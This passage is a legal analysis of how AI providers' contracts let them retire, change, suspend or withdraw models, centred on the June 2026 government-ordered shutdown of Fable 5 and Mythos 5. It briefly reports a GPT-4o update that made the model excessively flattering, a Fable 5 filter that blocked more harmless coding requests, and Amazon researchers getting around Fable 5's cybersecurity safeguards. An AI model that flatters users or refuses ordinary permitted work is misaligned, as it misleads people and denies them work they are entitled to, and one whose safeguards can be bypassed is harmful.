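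The insurer's better claim is under the documentation warranty, and it depends on why OpenAI retired GPT-5. If OpenAI wanted the computing capacity for something else, one day's notice contradicts its published policy of giving six months. If OpenAI had found a serious danger in GPT-5, the policy's safety exception applies, and retiring the model with one day's notice is consistent with the documentation. The exception may be the closest thing in OpenAI's public texts to an acknowledgement that it might have to remove a model quickly. But because it is an exception to a notice policy, it can only excuse short notice, and doesn't create a right to withdraw the model if the agreement gives none.

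A federal agency in the insurer's place would be better protected, because its version of the agreement provides for a refund and requires the agency's consent to a material reduction. OpenAI could still switch the model off for everyone, but doing so without the agency's consent would breach the agreement.

If the insurer had built on a Claude model under Anthropic's standard terms, Anthropic could have announced the model's retirement on 11 June and retired it from 10 August. Giving only a day's notice would break Anthropic's published practice, which has no safety exception, but probably not its contract, so the insurer would have a weaker promise of notice than it has from its actual provider. It could leave more easily, though, because it could end the agreement at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic would have to wait thirty days to end it without a reason. The order form would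 determine what happened to any spending commitment.

Twelve months' notice would have kept the model running on Google's cloud until June 2027, if the model counted as a service. Google could justify a one-day shutdown only if it offered a materially similar replacement or had a legal or security reason of the kind its standard terms have recognised.

### Changing a model without retiring it

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become excessively flattering. Fortune (2026) later reported that a version of GPT-4o had been criticised as so agreeable that it was "borderline sycophantic". OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT under the same name throughout.

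Under the section 2.3 wording that OpenAI published the following month, both the update and its reversal would count as periodic updates, and neither would clearly require notice. The clause seems to cover what the services do rather than how well they do it. A firm that used ChatGPT to criticise draft contracts might well argue that a flattering model had lost some functionality, but the model could still read and comment on a contract. The documentation warranty would help the firm only if OpenAI's documentation described the behaviour that had gone wrong.

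This makes it contractually far easier to change a model's behaviour than to remove the model. OpenAI can restore an earlier version or add a filter overnight without having to show that anyone misused the service. If the change made the model refuse a large share of legitimate requests, say from security researchers, the customer would have a good case for the exit right, but OpenAI could still make the change. In practice, though, restoring an earlier version works only if an update introduced the fault, because a model that was dangerous at release has no safe earlier version.

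Small changes of this kind are routine. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* recorded an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that improved its tone and cut down on teasing phrases at the end of answers.

API developers can usually avoid such surprises by naming a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of the plain "gpt-5". The provider is then supposed to leave that version unchanged until retiring it. This is again a matter of practice, since neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's main terms distinguishes dated versions from undated names, and OpenAI's right to update the services seems to cover both.

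A dated version doesn't outlast the rest of its model family. One developer asked in *Clarification needed* whether an OpenAI email about gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 meant that only the dated version was ending. The deprecations page lists both the dated and undated names, so both stop. The email gave the date as 10 December and the page gives 11 December, a small discrepancy that matters only if the customer has scheduled its switchover for the last day.

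Requests for a retired model normally fail. Google may be making retirement less disruptive for some models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced deprecations together with "automatic routing" for Argon and Gemini 2.5 models. Routing keeps a customer's software running, but a different model may be answering. A bank that has to validate each model before using it for credit decisions might prefer that requests fail, because a failure is easier to notice than a change of model.

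Moving to a replacement model can also require changes to the customer's software. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic rejects requests that set temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, to anything but the default. Its October 2026 API version removes the setting. A customer moving from Opus 4.5 to the recommended Opus 5.5 may therefore have to rewrite its software as well as retest it.

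### Previews and restricted models

Providers reserve the widest powers over models they label as previews. OpenAI may change beta services "at any time without notice", and the exit right in section 2.3 doesn't apply to them. Its service terms disclaim any warranty that a beta service will become generally available or run without interruption. Anthropic provides beta services "on a temporary basis" and warns that they may not suit production use. It also accepts much less liability for them.

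Anthropic's wording is better suited to withdrawing a model, because something provided temporarily can plainly end. OpenAI's right to "change" a beta service covers removal only if removal counts as a change. The right probably does cover removal when read with the disclaimer about availability.

Whether a model counts as a preview depends largely on how the provider labels it. OpenAI's definition covers services "identified as" alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation, regardless of how finished or widely used they are. Providers have sold some of their leading models as previews. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, its flagship at the time, as a preview in November 2025, and the forum user mijoharas complained about the lack of "proper production endpoints" for it. Anthropic has sold Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has used the label for specialised models, including gpt-5.5-cyber-preview.

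Gemini 3 Pro never left preview. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Deprecated March 9*, a post on the vendor ModelsLab's blog, reports that Google announced the model's retirement on 26 February 2026 and shut it down 11 days later. Three days before the shutdown, Google switched the "latest" name to Gemini 3.1 Pro, another preview. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a respondent on Google's developer forum told Vu_Thanh_Tung that Google's stated minimum notice is two weeks. If ModelsLab's dates are right, Google gave less notice than that. The respondent reasonably advised enterprises to use stable models, but this does little to help a customer who wants the most capable model and can get it only as a preview.

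Other previews have lasted much longer than their terms required. OpenAI gave gpt-5.5-cyber-preview almost three months, from 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027. Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 and, six months later, still had not set a retirement date. Customers can't count on this extra time, because the contracts allowed both companies to move faster.

Some models are available only to customers the provider has approved. Anthropic's standard terms let it discontinue programs that give this kind of access, possibly without notice, and no other clause in those terms expressly mentions discontinuing access to particular models. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply for it, and lists its retirement as "not sooner than" 9 November 2027. If the organisations get it through a program of this kind, the date gives them little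 protection, because it isn't in the contract that lets Anthropic discontinue the program. The promise of 60 days' notice may not protect them either, because it covers only "publicly released" models, and it is debatable whether that includes a model customers must apply for.

OpenAI runs a comparable program, Daybreak, with two tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders, according to its *Changelog* for August 2026. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms have no section on restricted-access programs. Unless Daybreak has its own terms, OpenAI would have to rely on its general rights to update the services or suspend a customer. OpenAI recommends replacing gpt-5.5-cyber-preview with "the most capable cyber model available to you", so a customer's replacement depends on which models OpenAI has approved it to use.

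## Ending the contract and rewriting its terms

A provider without a clear right to remove a model could instead end the customer's whole contract, or rewrite the contract to give itself that right. Anthropic and Google can end a standard contract on thirty days' notice without giving a reason, but OpenAI can't, at least under the May 2025 wording.

### Who may end the agreement

The table leaves insolvency aside.

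| Contract | Provider, without a reason | Customer, without a reason | For breach | Other grounds for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 (archived) | No general right | At any time, unless it bought a fixed term | After 30 days to fix it | Legal requirement; credible risk of harm; repeated or material policy violations; infringement |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | No general right | No general right | After 30 days to fix it | Unpaid fees; infringement |
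| Anthropic, November 2026 copy | 30 days' notice | At any time on notice | After 30 days to fix it | Unpaid fees; reasonable belief that the law prohibits supply |
| Google Cloud, April 2026, with the September change | 30 days' notice | At any time on notice, subject to spending commitments | After 30 days, or at once if Google reasonably finds the customer's breach incurable | Reasonable belief that supply would break the law, or that the customer broke bribery or export laws |

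OpenAI's May 2025 agreement runs for the term in the order form, and neither side may end it early without cause. Either side may terminate if the other becomes insolvent, stops doing business, or commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within thirty days of written notice. If the order form provides for renewal, a side that doesn't want to renew must give notice at least thirty days before the next term starts.

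If OpenAI materially weakens the security of its services as a whole, a customer may end the contract, but only within five business days of the update. This deadline is easy to miss because the clause doesn't require OpenAI to tell anyone about the update. In the US government version, the period starts when the agency becomes aware of the update.

The 2023 terms gave both sides more freedom to end the contract. Customers without a fixed term could leave by deleting their accounts, and OpenAI could end the agreement, or a single order form, to prevent a credible risk of harm. The agreement that replaced those terms on 31 May 2025 contains neither right. *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, notes that the new text assumes an order form with a service term. That fits poorly with a developer who pays by usage and has not agreed to any duration. The missing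 right to leave does such a developer little harm, because they can just stop sending requests. But read literally, the agreement gives OpenAI no general right to close the account of a usage-based customer who has paid its bills and broken no rules.

An Anthropic customer can end the contract as soon as Anthropic receives its notice. Anthropic can end it just as quickly if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from supplying the customer.

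Google Cloud can end a single order form and leave the rest of the agreement in place, whereas OpenAI's clause ends the agreement "including all Order Forms". A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that in September 2026 Google also gave itself the right to terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach can't be cured. Customers didn't get the same right, and would still have to wait thirty days to terminate after a breach that can't be cured, such as Google leaking their confidential data.

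ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* dates the current Google text to 12 October 2026. ConductAtlas' machine-written summary reports that Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents. If a customer's agent broke an export-control rule, Google could argue that the breach was incurable and end the contract the next day.

### The infringement clause

OpenAI's agreement lets it remove a working service, but only for intellectual property reasons. If OpenAI reasonably believes that a third party is likely to sue for infringement over any part of its services, it must obtain the right for the customer to continue using the service, or replace or modify it. If neither is commercially practicable, OpenAI may end the agreement on written notice and refund "any prepaid amounts for unused Services". The customer must promptly follow reasonable instructions, including an instruction to "cease use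 of the Service".

If novelists were preparing to sue over the books used to train one of its models, OpenAI could switch customers to a different model and tell them to stop using the old one. It wouldn't have to wait for the lawsuit, show that any customer had done something wrong or give advance notice.

This would be a workable emergency-withdrawal clause if "infringement Claim" were replaced with "serious harm to the public". As written, it doesn't cover a model that is dangerous but infringes nobody's rights. It also weakens any argument that OpenAI has an unwritten power to withdraw dangerous models, since OpenAI wrote a removal power for infringement and could have written one for safety. But the clause suggests that customers will accept removal without fault or a fixed notice period if the trigger is specific and the provider refunds them.

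The last step of OpenAI's clause is oddly broad, because it ends the whole agreement even if only one model infringes. Google Cloud may suspend or terminate the customer's use of only the "impacted Services", which better suits removing a single model, but its clause doesn't mention a refund. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against infringement claims, but its terms contain no matching right to replace or withdraw the service.

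### Why termination is a poor way to withdraw one model

Suppose Anthropic finds a serious danger in one Claude model and relies on its right to terminate for convenience. It would have to notify every customer, and a notice takes effect only when the customer receives it. The contracts would then stay in force for thirty days, so Anthropic would need some other right to switch the model off during that time. After that, customers would lose every Claude model, including those they were using safely, and Anthropic would need new contracts with all the customers it wanted to keep.

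The same thirty-day period would apply to Google. Ending one order form would be less drastic than ending the whole agreement, but an order form can cover many services. OpenAI would find it even harder to end its contracts, because it would need a material breach by each customer, and most customers of a dangerous model would not have committed one.

Termination makes more sense when the danger comes from the customer. If a company keeps using a model to run scams, the provider has good reason to end that company's access to every model. Even then, the provider would normally suspend access first, because suspension works immediately.

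### What the customer still owes

Leaving OpenAI early can be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due at once unless the customer terminated "for cause".

Suppose a customer has committed to spend $3 million, and has paid for and used $1 million of service, when OpenAI removes the model the customer's product depends on. OpenAI notifies the customer that it has materially reduced the service, and the customer exercises its right to end the contract. If that isn't termination for cause, the customer immediately owes the remaining $2 million for service it won't receive.

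The customer would argue that it is terminating for cause, because it can leave only when OpenAI has made the service worse, and because the right to leave is almost worthless if using that right costs $2 million. This argument has some merit but would probably fail, because "for cause" normally means that the other side has seriously breached the contract.

A safer option for the customer is to show that removing the model was a material breach, for example because OpenAI gave less notice than its documentation promised. The customer would give written notice of the breach, and if OpenAI didn't fix it within thirty days, the customer could terminate for cause without the $2 million falling due at once. But if a tribunal later found that the breach wasn't material, the customer would have had no right to terminate on this ground and could owe the full amount.

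Even if a customer is right about the breach, the exception only stops the unpaid commitment from falling due *immediately*. It doesn't cancel the commitment, which the agreement elsewhere calls "non-cancellable" unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. OpenAI could therefore try to collect the $2 million on the original payment dates. A tribunal would probably refuse to make a customer pay for services it lost through OpenAI's own breach, but a sentence in the order form cancelling the commitment in that case would remove the doubt.

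The result is even stranger if OpenAI ends the agreement over an infringement claim. The exception covers only termination *by the customer*, so the $2 million would fall due even though the customer had done nothing. Once paid, the money would arguably become a "prepaid amount for unused Services", which OpenAI must refund. The sensible reading is that the customer owes nothing further.

For many customers, staying is the best choice. They still have to spend the $2 million, but they can spend it on other models. They also can't easily avoid paying by citing events beyond their control, because the force majeure clause in the January 2026 agreement excuses other failures caused by such events but not failures to pay, according to ConductAtlas.

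Fees are still generally non-refundable under the January 2026 agreement, whose wording ConductAtlas reproduces. Under separate terms updated on the same date, OpenAI doesn't refund prepaid credits unless the law requires it, and unused credits normally expire after a year. A customer that has bought $50,000 of credits and used $20,000 when its preferred model disappears can spend the other $30,000 on different models or lose it. If OpenAI terminates because of infringement, the main agreement promises a refund, which conflicts with the credit terms. The May 2025 ranking of documents doesn't mention the credit terms, but the customer has the better case because the main agreement's promise covers this specific situation.

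US government buyers avoid most of these problems. OpenAI's terms for them omit the sentence that makes unpaid commitments due on termination. If an agency had paid $1 million for a service and used $700,000 of it when OpenAI discontinued the service, the agency would be entitled to a $300,000 refund.

Anthropic's main terms have no clause on minimum commitments or refunds. The customer must pay "fees incurred by its account", so a customer who pays by usage owes only for what it used before termination. Prepaid credits come under separate Supplemental Credits Terms. What happens to the $2 million would depend on the order form. If the form said nothing about early termination, the customer would argue that its promise to spend ended with its access, and Anthropic would argue that the customer had promised a fixed sum. The customer's argument would be much stronger if Anthropic had ended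 the contract for convenience.

Google Cloud customers can terminate at any time, "subject to any financial commitments" in an order form or addendum. On termination, all fees owed become due with the final bill. That clearly covers services already used but may not cover the unspent $2 million, which again depends mainly on the order form. The standard terms refund billing errors as credit rather than cash, and provide no general refund on termination.

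### How a provider changes its own contract

All three companies can revise their standard terms without the customer's signature, but they differ in how long the customer has to react and whether the customer can end the contract.

Anthropic's updates to its terms take effect thirty days after it posts them or the customer otherwise receives notice. Updates made in response to a change in law or regulation take effect immediately. Neither kind of update applies retroactively, but both apply to customers partway through an order. A customer who objects can end the agreement before the thirty days are up, though its order form may still require it to pay a minimum commitment.

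OpenAI must give at least thirty days' notice of any update that it decides, "in its sole judgment", materially affects a customer's rights or obligations. If the law requires the update, OpenAI must give as much notice as is reasonably possible. Other updates take effect when posted. A customer who disagrees with an update may stop using the services or "terminate this Agreement under Section 11". But section 11 allows termination only for breach or insolvency, and a permitted update is neither. A company that bought a year's subscription on OpenAI's website may therefore have to keep paying even if it stops using the service.

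OpenAI has already used an update to change its customers' rights to end the contract. The new agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, and its version code suggests that OpenAI completed it thirty days earlier, on 1 May. If continued use counted as acceptance, as it does under the new agreement, a developer who kept sending requests in June 2025 lost the right to end the contract simply by deleting its account.

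Google Cloud also waits thirty days before material changes to its terms take effect, but changes that concern new functionality or that the law requires take effect immediately. Customers may respond by terminating for convenience, subject to their spending commitments. Customers who signed an offline version keep that version. Google revises the online text often. A version history captured by ConductAtlas lists five versions dated between February and September 2026, and Google published another in October.

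### Could a provider add an emergency-withdrawal right?

None of the three update clauses prevents a provider from posting a new term that lets it withdraw any model immediately if it reasonably believes the model poses a serious risk to the public. Statutory limits on one-sided changes may still apply.

The provider would have to add the clause before needing it. If Anthropic had posted such a clause on the day it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it would have taken effect 27 days after Anthropic disabled the model. The faster route for changes in law wouldn't help with a danger that Anthropic discovered itself.

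Once in effect, the clause would bind all of Anthropic's customers on standard terms. The effect is less clear for a customer whose signed order form promised a specific model until a set date. Anthropic's right to make updates covers only "these Terms", so the customer could argue that a posted clause can't override a separate promise that both sides signed. That argument is probably right, but the main terms don't specify whether an order form overrides them, so the order form should include a clause giving it priority.

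After thirty days, OpenAI could bind customers who ordered through its website to updated terms. Customers with signed order forms would normally be exempt until they signed new ones. However, updates that relate to "a Service or feature launched after an Order Form is signed" take effect when the customer first uses that service or feature. A new model fits that description fairly well. A customer that signed in January and began using a model launched in June might therefore be bound by a withdrawal clause covering that model, while keeping its old rights over the models it started with. This exception could matter a great deal because an unnoticed danger is most likely to be in a new model.

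OpenAI might prefer to put the clause in its service terms, which take priority over the main agreement. Those terms already include removal rights for some products. For example, OpenAI can end the licence for downloadable software by giving written notice, with no reason or minimum notice period required. But the exemption for signed order forms also covers updates to the service terms, and that priority doesn't help OpenAI if the new clause never becomes part of the customer's contract.

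Google would have less need for a new clause, because Google Cloud's April 2026 terms still waived the twelve-month notice rule for changes that address a material security risk. If Google wanted broader wording, the main agreement would be a better place for it, because that agreement takes precedence over the service-specific terms. Google could also argue that a new Gemini model is new functionality, so a withdrawal clause for that model would apply from launch day.

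OpenAI couldn't bind US government buyers by posting a new clause, because its agreement with them requires both sides to sign any material update. Private customers with fully negotiated contracts may have similar protection. A provider would have to negotiate the right to withdraw a model with each of these customers, most likely when their agreements came up for renewal, before it could withdraw the model from everyone without breaching any contract.

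## Stopping service because the law requires it

A provider doesn't have to wait the usual thirty days when the law forbids it to continue service. The wording can be tested against a real case from June 2026, when Anthropic relied on a legal order to withdraw two models from all its customers in one evening.

### Who decides what the law requires

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets it limit or suspend a customer's access if "it is required to do so by law". The law must actually require this, so if a tribunal later finds that it didn't, OpenAI had no right to suspend on this ground, however careful it was. Anthropic has a lower threshold, because it may suspend a customer or immediately end the contract if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits it from supplying that customer.

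Suppose a screening tool flags a customer because its name nearly matches that of a company under US sanctions. Anthropic can suspend the customer at once if it has good reason to believe the match is correct, even if it turns out to be false. OpenAI would breach its agreement by suspending the customer over a false match, because the law never required the suspension.

OpenAI's wording is also stricter in that the law must require the suspension itself. If OpenAI could comply by blocking one country or adding a filter, a customer elsewhere could argue that the law did not require OpenAI to suspend that customer's access.

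Google's cloud terms let Google terminate if it reasonably believes that providing the service would break the law. But the legal exception to its twelve months' notice, in the August 2020 wording, covers only changes actually "required to comply with applicable law". Google's general terms, which apply outside its cloud business, refer to a legal requirement or a court order, according to ConductAtlas.

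In November 2019, Google's clause on changes to its data-processing terms used broader wording, covering law, regulations, court orders and "guidance issued by a governmental regulator or agency". Companies don't usually have to follow guidance, so listing it separately suggests that "law" alone doesn't include it. The difference matters because officials may ask a provider to act before they order it to, as they did in June 2026.

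| What the provider faces | OpenAI: "required to do so by law" | Anthropic: reasonable belief that the law prohibits supply |
|---|---|---|
| Binding order | Met, as far as the order reaches | Met, as far as the order reaches |
| Request from an official, with no order | Not met | Met only if the request shows that supply is already illegal |
| Pending investigation | Not met | Met only if it gives good reason to believe that supply is illegal |
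| The provider's own voluntary commitment | Not met, unless an authority makes it binding | Not met, unless an authority makes it binding |

A request to withdraw a model doesn't make supplying it illegal, even if it comes with a threat to order the withdrawal later. In late June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI could agree without relying on a contract clause, because its customers didn't have the model yet. If the request had come a week after a general launch, OpenAI would have been taking the model away from paying customers without a legal requirement to justify it.

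An investigation might help Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. If investigators tell Anthropic that a customer is a front for a sanctioned company, and show it convincing records, Anthropic can act on a reasonable belief without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI could suspend too, but it would be betting that the investigators were right. (Both companies might also have a separate ground in the customer's own breach.)

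A voluntary commitment is the weakest basis for stopping service. If a provider promises a government that it will pause a dangerous model and then doesn't, it may damage an important relationship, but it hasn't broken the law. It also can't normally give itself new rights against its customers by making a promise to someone else.

### Laws that can force a withdrawal

Export controls can work fastest. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inform one company by confidential letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this "is informed" procedure can also reach dealings inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

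A licence requirement makes the covered supply illegal until the company gets a licence. That should be enough to satisfy both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's, even though the requirement isn't strictly a ban.

Sanctions usually target particular countries, companies or people, so a provider has to drop some customers but can keep running the model for the rest. The US Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. Sanctions are harder to use against a model itself, partly because Congress has barred the use of the main sanctions statute to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

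A court order can also compel withdrawal. If a judge in a copyright case orders a provider to stop offering a model, the provider meets either test for every customer the order covers. A provider that settles the case by promising to remove the model is in a weaker position, because it chose to make that promise. Its position would be stronger if the court turned the settlement into an order.

In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it could fairly treat such a request as a legal requirement. The Commission may also accept a provider's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make that commitment binding. Duties on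 providers of these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

These powers cover the EU market. An order to withdraw a model from that market would justify stopping service to a bank in Milan, but would not by itself justify stopping service to one in Chicago.

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 20, the provider of such a system must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to consider that it doesn't comply with the Act. This duty applies even if no regulator has intervened. It will often fall on a business that builds a product on an API, such as a recruitment tool, rather than on the company that supplies the model. The business might have to withdraw its product while still owing its model provider a minimum commitment. The high-risk rules were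 originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program.

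A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release, and that the government hadn't objected.

On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon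 said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, later wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

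In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting the Mythos or Fable models "to any destination worldwide" or supplying them to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department also threatened the company with prosecution, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

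Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10pm. A US official told Axios (in *How the world's top AI models were revived*) that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. The official said Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

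### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the method Amazon found. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations.

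Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected to the directive's reasons and process. The company said it had seen only a narrow bypass, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

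Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. On 14 June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked officials to lift the restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

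The government's caution also had some support. Two federal bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, told Anthropic that its first changes to the safeguards weren't good enough, a US official told Axios. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a company can't easily describe a class of models as exceptionally dangerous and then defend one by saying that other models can do the same things. This tension in Anthropic's position is less sharp than it looks, because its claim was about what the bypass unlocked, not everything the underlying model could do.

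### What customers lost, and what they got back

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so a company whose software let it choose a different model could switch that evening. Switching took more work for others. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised businesses to look for internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that might still be sending requests to the disabled models. It also warned that a replacement model might need its own validation or conflict with promises the business had made to its customers.

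Some security teams lost access to Mythos 5 while searching their own systems for weaknesses. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown.

*Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), a brief trade report from Tech Jacks Solutions, states that Anthropic offered prorated refunds to Pro, Max and Team subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Team is a business plan, but the report doesn't mention developers who pay for API usage. Those developers would not have paid for requests the model never answered, but they would have had to bear the cost of switching.

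Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The exemption did not apply to Fable 5.

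On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "followed soon after". Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

Sources count the length of the shutdown differently. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 18 days, the time until the government lifted the controls. Customers waited 19 days, from the evening of 12 June to 1 July. Axios refers to a 20-day showdown.

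As part of the resolution, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the partners could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised to report significant safeguard failures quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It added a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

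The restored model was therefore slightly different from the one customers had lost. The new filter blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. Anthropic's terms didn't promise that a suspended model would return unchanged.

### Did the directive count as law?

Several lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the power to issue the directive. One of the regulations he cited concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. A customer who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls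 if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS didn't already have it.

The best counterargument is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because a determined engineer can also recover source code from compiled software, yet the regulations don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

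Members of Congress also questioned the process. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice steps. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, *News and Updates*). That rule concerns computing hardware, so it doesn't settle whether access to a model is an export.

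Anthropic's contract largely protects it from this uncertainty, because Anthropic needed only a reasonable belief that the law prohibited supply. A signed letter from the Commerce Secretary is a very good reason to believe that. Even if a court later held that the letter exceeded his powers, Anthropic's belief on 12 June would still have been reasonable.

OpenAI would be more exposed than Anthropic if it received a similar letter and a court later struck the letter down. A customer could argue that the law had never "required" anything. OpenAI would answer that a company must obey an official order until a court sets it aside, especially if disobedience could be a crime. A tribunal would probably agree with OpenAI, but Anthropic's wording largely avoids the dispute.

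### Which clause covered American customers?

The harder problem for Anthropic is that the directive still allowed it to serve some customers. The regulations' definition of a "foreign person" excludes US citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. The letter also covered exports to any destination, so it affected an American working in Paris but not a US citizen using Fable 5 in Ohio.

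The clause clearly applied to a French bank, for example, because the bank is a foreign person and the law prohibited supply to it. A California software company is American, but if its developers in Canada were not, Anthropic couldn't lawfully let them use the model, and it had no reliable way to tell which requests came from them. It therefore had good grounds to suspend the company's access, at least until the company could show that only permitted staff were using the model.

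The third customer is an Ohio accounting firm with six employees, all US citizens, that uses Fable 5 only in its own office. The directive did not make it illegal to serve this firm.

Anthropic's clause applies if its "provision of the Services to Customer" is prohibited, and the customer here is the Ohio firm. Anthropic would say that it couldn't distinguish the firm from a foreign one, and that the directive took effect immediately. It had only a few hours to act, so it was reasonable to treat every unverified customer as one that the law might forbid it to serve.

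That is a sensible response for a company that has just received such a letter, but it isn't quite what the clause covers, because believing that a customer might be foreign is different from believing that supplying it is prohibited. A tribunal would probably allow Anthropic some leeway on the first night. Anthropic's argument gets weaker each day, because the firm could have sent copies of six passports, and the terms already oblige customers to cooperate with identity checks.

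The firm could also argue that, because the terms forbid customers to give access to anyone whom US law excludes, Anthropic could have told its American customers about the directive and relied on them to obey it. However, Anthropic had good reason not to rely on a customer's promise alone, because the promise wouldn't necessarily protect Anthropic from prosecution if the customer broke it.

Anthropic may also suspend a customer if serving it "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". This ground fits the Ohio firm better because it doesn't depend on the firm's nationality. To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to build a nationality check for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and run the model without its foreign employees, whom the directive barred from using it.

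The clause refers to the cost of providing the services, not the cost of checking one customer, which weakens any argument by the firm that checking six passports costs almost nothing. Anthropic also couldn't have checked this firm without deciding how to check its other customers. Even if the ground covers only the cost of complying with new legal requirements, the cost of a nationality check would qualify.

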